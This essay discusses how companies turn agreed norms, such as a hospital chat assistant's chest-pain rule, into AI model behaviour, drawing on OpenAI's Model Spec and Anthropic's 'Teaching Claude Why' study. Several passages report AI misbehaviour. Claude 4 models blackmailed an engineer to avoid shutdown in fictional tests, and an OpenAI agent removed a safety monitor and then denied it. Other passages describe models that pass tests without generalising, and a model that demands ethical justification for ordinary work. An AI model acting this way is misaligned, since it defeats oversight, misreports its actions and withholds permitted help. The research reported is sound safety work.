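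OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 so that models would use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, while developers and users give directions within those boundaries. OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Because the revision is already out, the answers can affect only a later version.

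Microsoft sought comments earlier in the process. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation in September on a draft code of conduct for the company's models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. The draft is closer to a JAD facilitator's straw man, because people can comment before anyone builds on it. But few patients or bus drivers are likely to read 37 pages, and Microsoft will decide which comments to accept.

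### Who can switch the rule off

Adoption is also a matter of degree. OpenAI divides the Model Spec into hard rules, which developers and users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. Some defaults, such as those on tone, can change when the context suggests it, while others, such as truthfulness, change only if someone explicitly asks.

If the company made rule B a hard rule, nobody could get a joke about a sacred figure. If it made rule B a default, anyone could get one by asking for it specifically, but a general request for something funny about the religion would not produce one. The six members of the religion who opposed rule B might accept it as a default, but some of the 14 who supported it might feel cheated.

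A workshop that produces only the wording leaves this choice to the company. At the hospital, this would be like agreeing that staff must enter the allergies but letting the programmers decide whether the screen requires them.

### From a sentence to behaviour

A nurse can check the finished admissions screen in a few seconds by trying to open a record without an arrival time.

The rule for the chat assistant was "If someone describes chest pain, tell them to call an ambulance before answering anything else." A model has to interpret this sentence, whether the developer uses it as an instruction, in training or in grading. No programmer translates it into code that decides what counts as chest pain.

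| Use | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model reads the rule along with each message | It decides that tightness after a heavy meal is not chest pain |
| Training | The developer adjusts the model with examples or documents based on the rule | It learns to react to the words "chest pain" and misses "an elephant is sitting on me" |
| Grading | A second model scores answers against the rule | It gives full marks to an answer that mentions the ambulance in the last line |

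The published text may also differ from the material used to train the model. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers and does not treat it as a full account of how it trains its models. Participants who see their sentence in the published Spec therefore know what the company intends, but not how it trained the model.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the text, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently when the situation changes. The assistant that reacts only to the words "chest pain" would have this last problem but would pass any test that used those words.

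The October revision repeats the admission. It lists honesty and transparency as one of its five values. Constantin notes that a week before the revision came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Rules that give no clear answer

Sometimes the text itself is at fault. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used a model to write requests that forced a trade-off between two legitimate values. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found more than 70,000 cases in which the answers differed substantially.

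Different policies could explain such differences between companies, but OpenAI's own models also disagreed with one another, and they broke the Model Spec far more often where they disagreed. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles that contradicted each other or were too vague. The models they used as judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied, so a company that grades answers this way may be measuring the judge's interpretation of the Spec as much as the model's behaviour.

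The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, and OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec, so their results do not show how often a model goes wrong in an ordinary conversation today. The results do suggest an easy test for a workshop. The organisers could give the draft to several models, collect the scenarios on which the models disagree, and bring those back to the group the next morning.

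OpenAI applies a similar standard when it writes rules. One reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic message that another reader recognises as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. OpenAI also wants the text to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them". For example, the Spec openly addresses the conflict between warmth and honesty. The model should be polite but not tell white lies that amount to flattery.

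For the same reason, the Spec includes short examples, usually with one answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model provides the plan in the good answer, but first demands an ethical justification in the bad one.

Examples help only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in difficult cases. Workshop participants could easily make the same mistake by choosing a user with crushing chest pain and a numb left arm. Everyone will agree about that user, but an engineer learns more from the harder case of the man with the heavy meal.

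### Teaching the reasons

The best recent evidence on how to get a model to follow a specification comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes acted unethically in fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report several attempts to fix this. They think the main cause was that most earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which had not prepared the models to act on their own.

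Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model did the right thing, but this helped surprisingly little. They then produced new answers in which the model also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values.

| Added training | Bad behaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with better reasoning | About 3% |
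| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | About 1% |

In the training for the last row, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gave careful advice. The model never had to act itself, so the training looked quite unlike the tests. It also used only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above. The resulting model also did best overall on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

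Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not produce the same general improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

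They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training.

To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. The answers may therefore have improved in ways other than giving reasons, so the experiment does not quite show that reasons matter more than rules.

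The quality of the answers mattered. In a final step, Claude rewrote the advice answers to fit the constitution better. The rate of bad behaviour was 1% with this step and 19% without it. Advice nearly always contains some reasons, so a mediocre explanation was apparently not enough.

The researchers add that they worked mainly with smaller models, tested a limited set of situations, and do not fully understand why some of the methods work. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the story called the AI something other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour may be tied to the name. This result is relevant to a hospital that plans to give its assistant a friendly name.

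Kutasov and colleagues do not present these methods as a complete solution. For example, they do not believe the methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. A workshop's sponsor should therefore not assume that its engineers will find a good method for every norm.

### What a workshop should hand over

If a model has to interpret a rule, giving the engineers the reasons along with the rule should help. The reason for the chest-pain rule might be that a delay of minutes can kill someone, while a false alarm wastes an ambulance trip. A model that had learned this might also recognise the urgency when one side of a user's face suddenly droops, a possible sign of a stroke that the rule does not mention.

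The evidence for this is indirect. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude wrote the reasons, and the company's constitution set the standard for them. Nobody seems to have tested whether reasons from a group of therapists or patients have the same effect.

Reasons can also be harder to agree on than rules. One member of the religion may support rule B because mocking a prophet is wrong, and another because mockery starts fights. They would disagree about a joke that nobody else will see. If the group had to settle on one reason, it might lose a rule its members all support, so the scribe should record both reasons and the cases on which they differ.

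There is a stronger case for including test cases in the final document. They let a developer check whether a new model follows the rule, and they show what the participants meant where the wording is unclear. OpenAI already uses its own cases this way. In March 2026, it released a set of scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible with a few examples for each point. Newer models did better on them than older ones. OpenAI believes that most of the improvement is real and that a small part comes from judging older models by rules written later.

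However, Anthropic's results suggest that a model trained on all of the cases may learn those cases and little else. The workshop would then have no way of finding out. If the hospital's group writes 40 scenarios, it could give the engineers 20 and keep the other 20 sealed until the model is ready. The sealed scenarios should differ in kind as well as in wording. If the first 20 are all about chest pain, some of the others should be about strokes, overdoses or a user asking on behalf of a neighbour.

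Even with good reasons and sealed cases, the participants would have to come back after training to check the model's behaviour. In a JAD project, the people who signed the requirement can recognise the finished screen as what they asked for. People who wrote a norm may find that the model follows it to the letter and still behaves in a way they dislike, such as telling an anxious teenager six times in one conversation to call an ambulance. The experts in OpenAI's mental-health workshops wanted to see their rules at work for much the same reason.

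No study above compares a specification whose writers returned with one whose writers did not. The case for a return visit rests on how often a model's behaviour differs from the text, and on some experience outside AI. Gordon describes how Evanston, Illinois, obtained data in 2022 showing that life expectancy in one mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. The city let residents examine and question the data before publishing it, and Gordon reports that they became willing to work with the city on the problem. A company might earn some of the same goodwill by showing participants a model's failures before it announces that the model follows their rules.

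A single visit would not be enough, because developers replace their models often and a new model may apply the same rule differently. Bringing 20 people back for each release would be impractical. The developer could instead run the sealed cases on every new model, have a person check the grading, and recall a few participants for an hour or two when an answer changes or the graders disagree. The developer would need to budget for their time before the first workshop.
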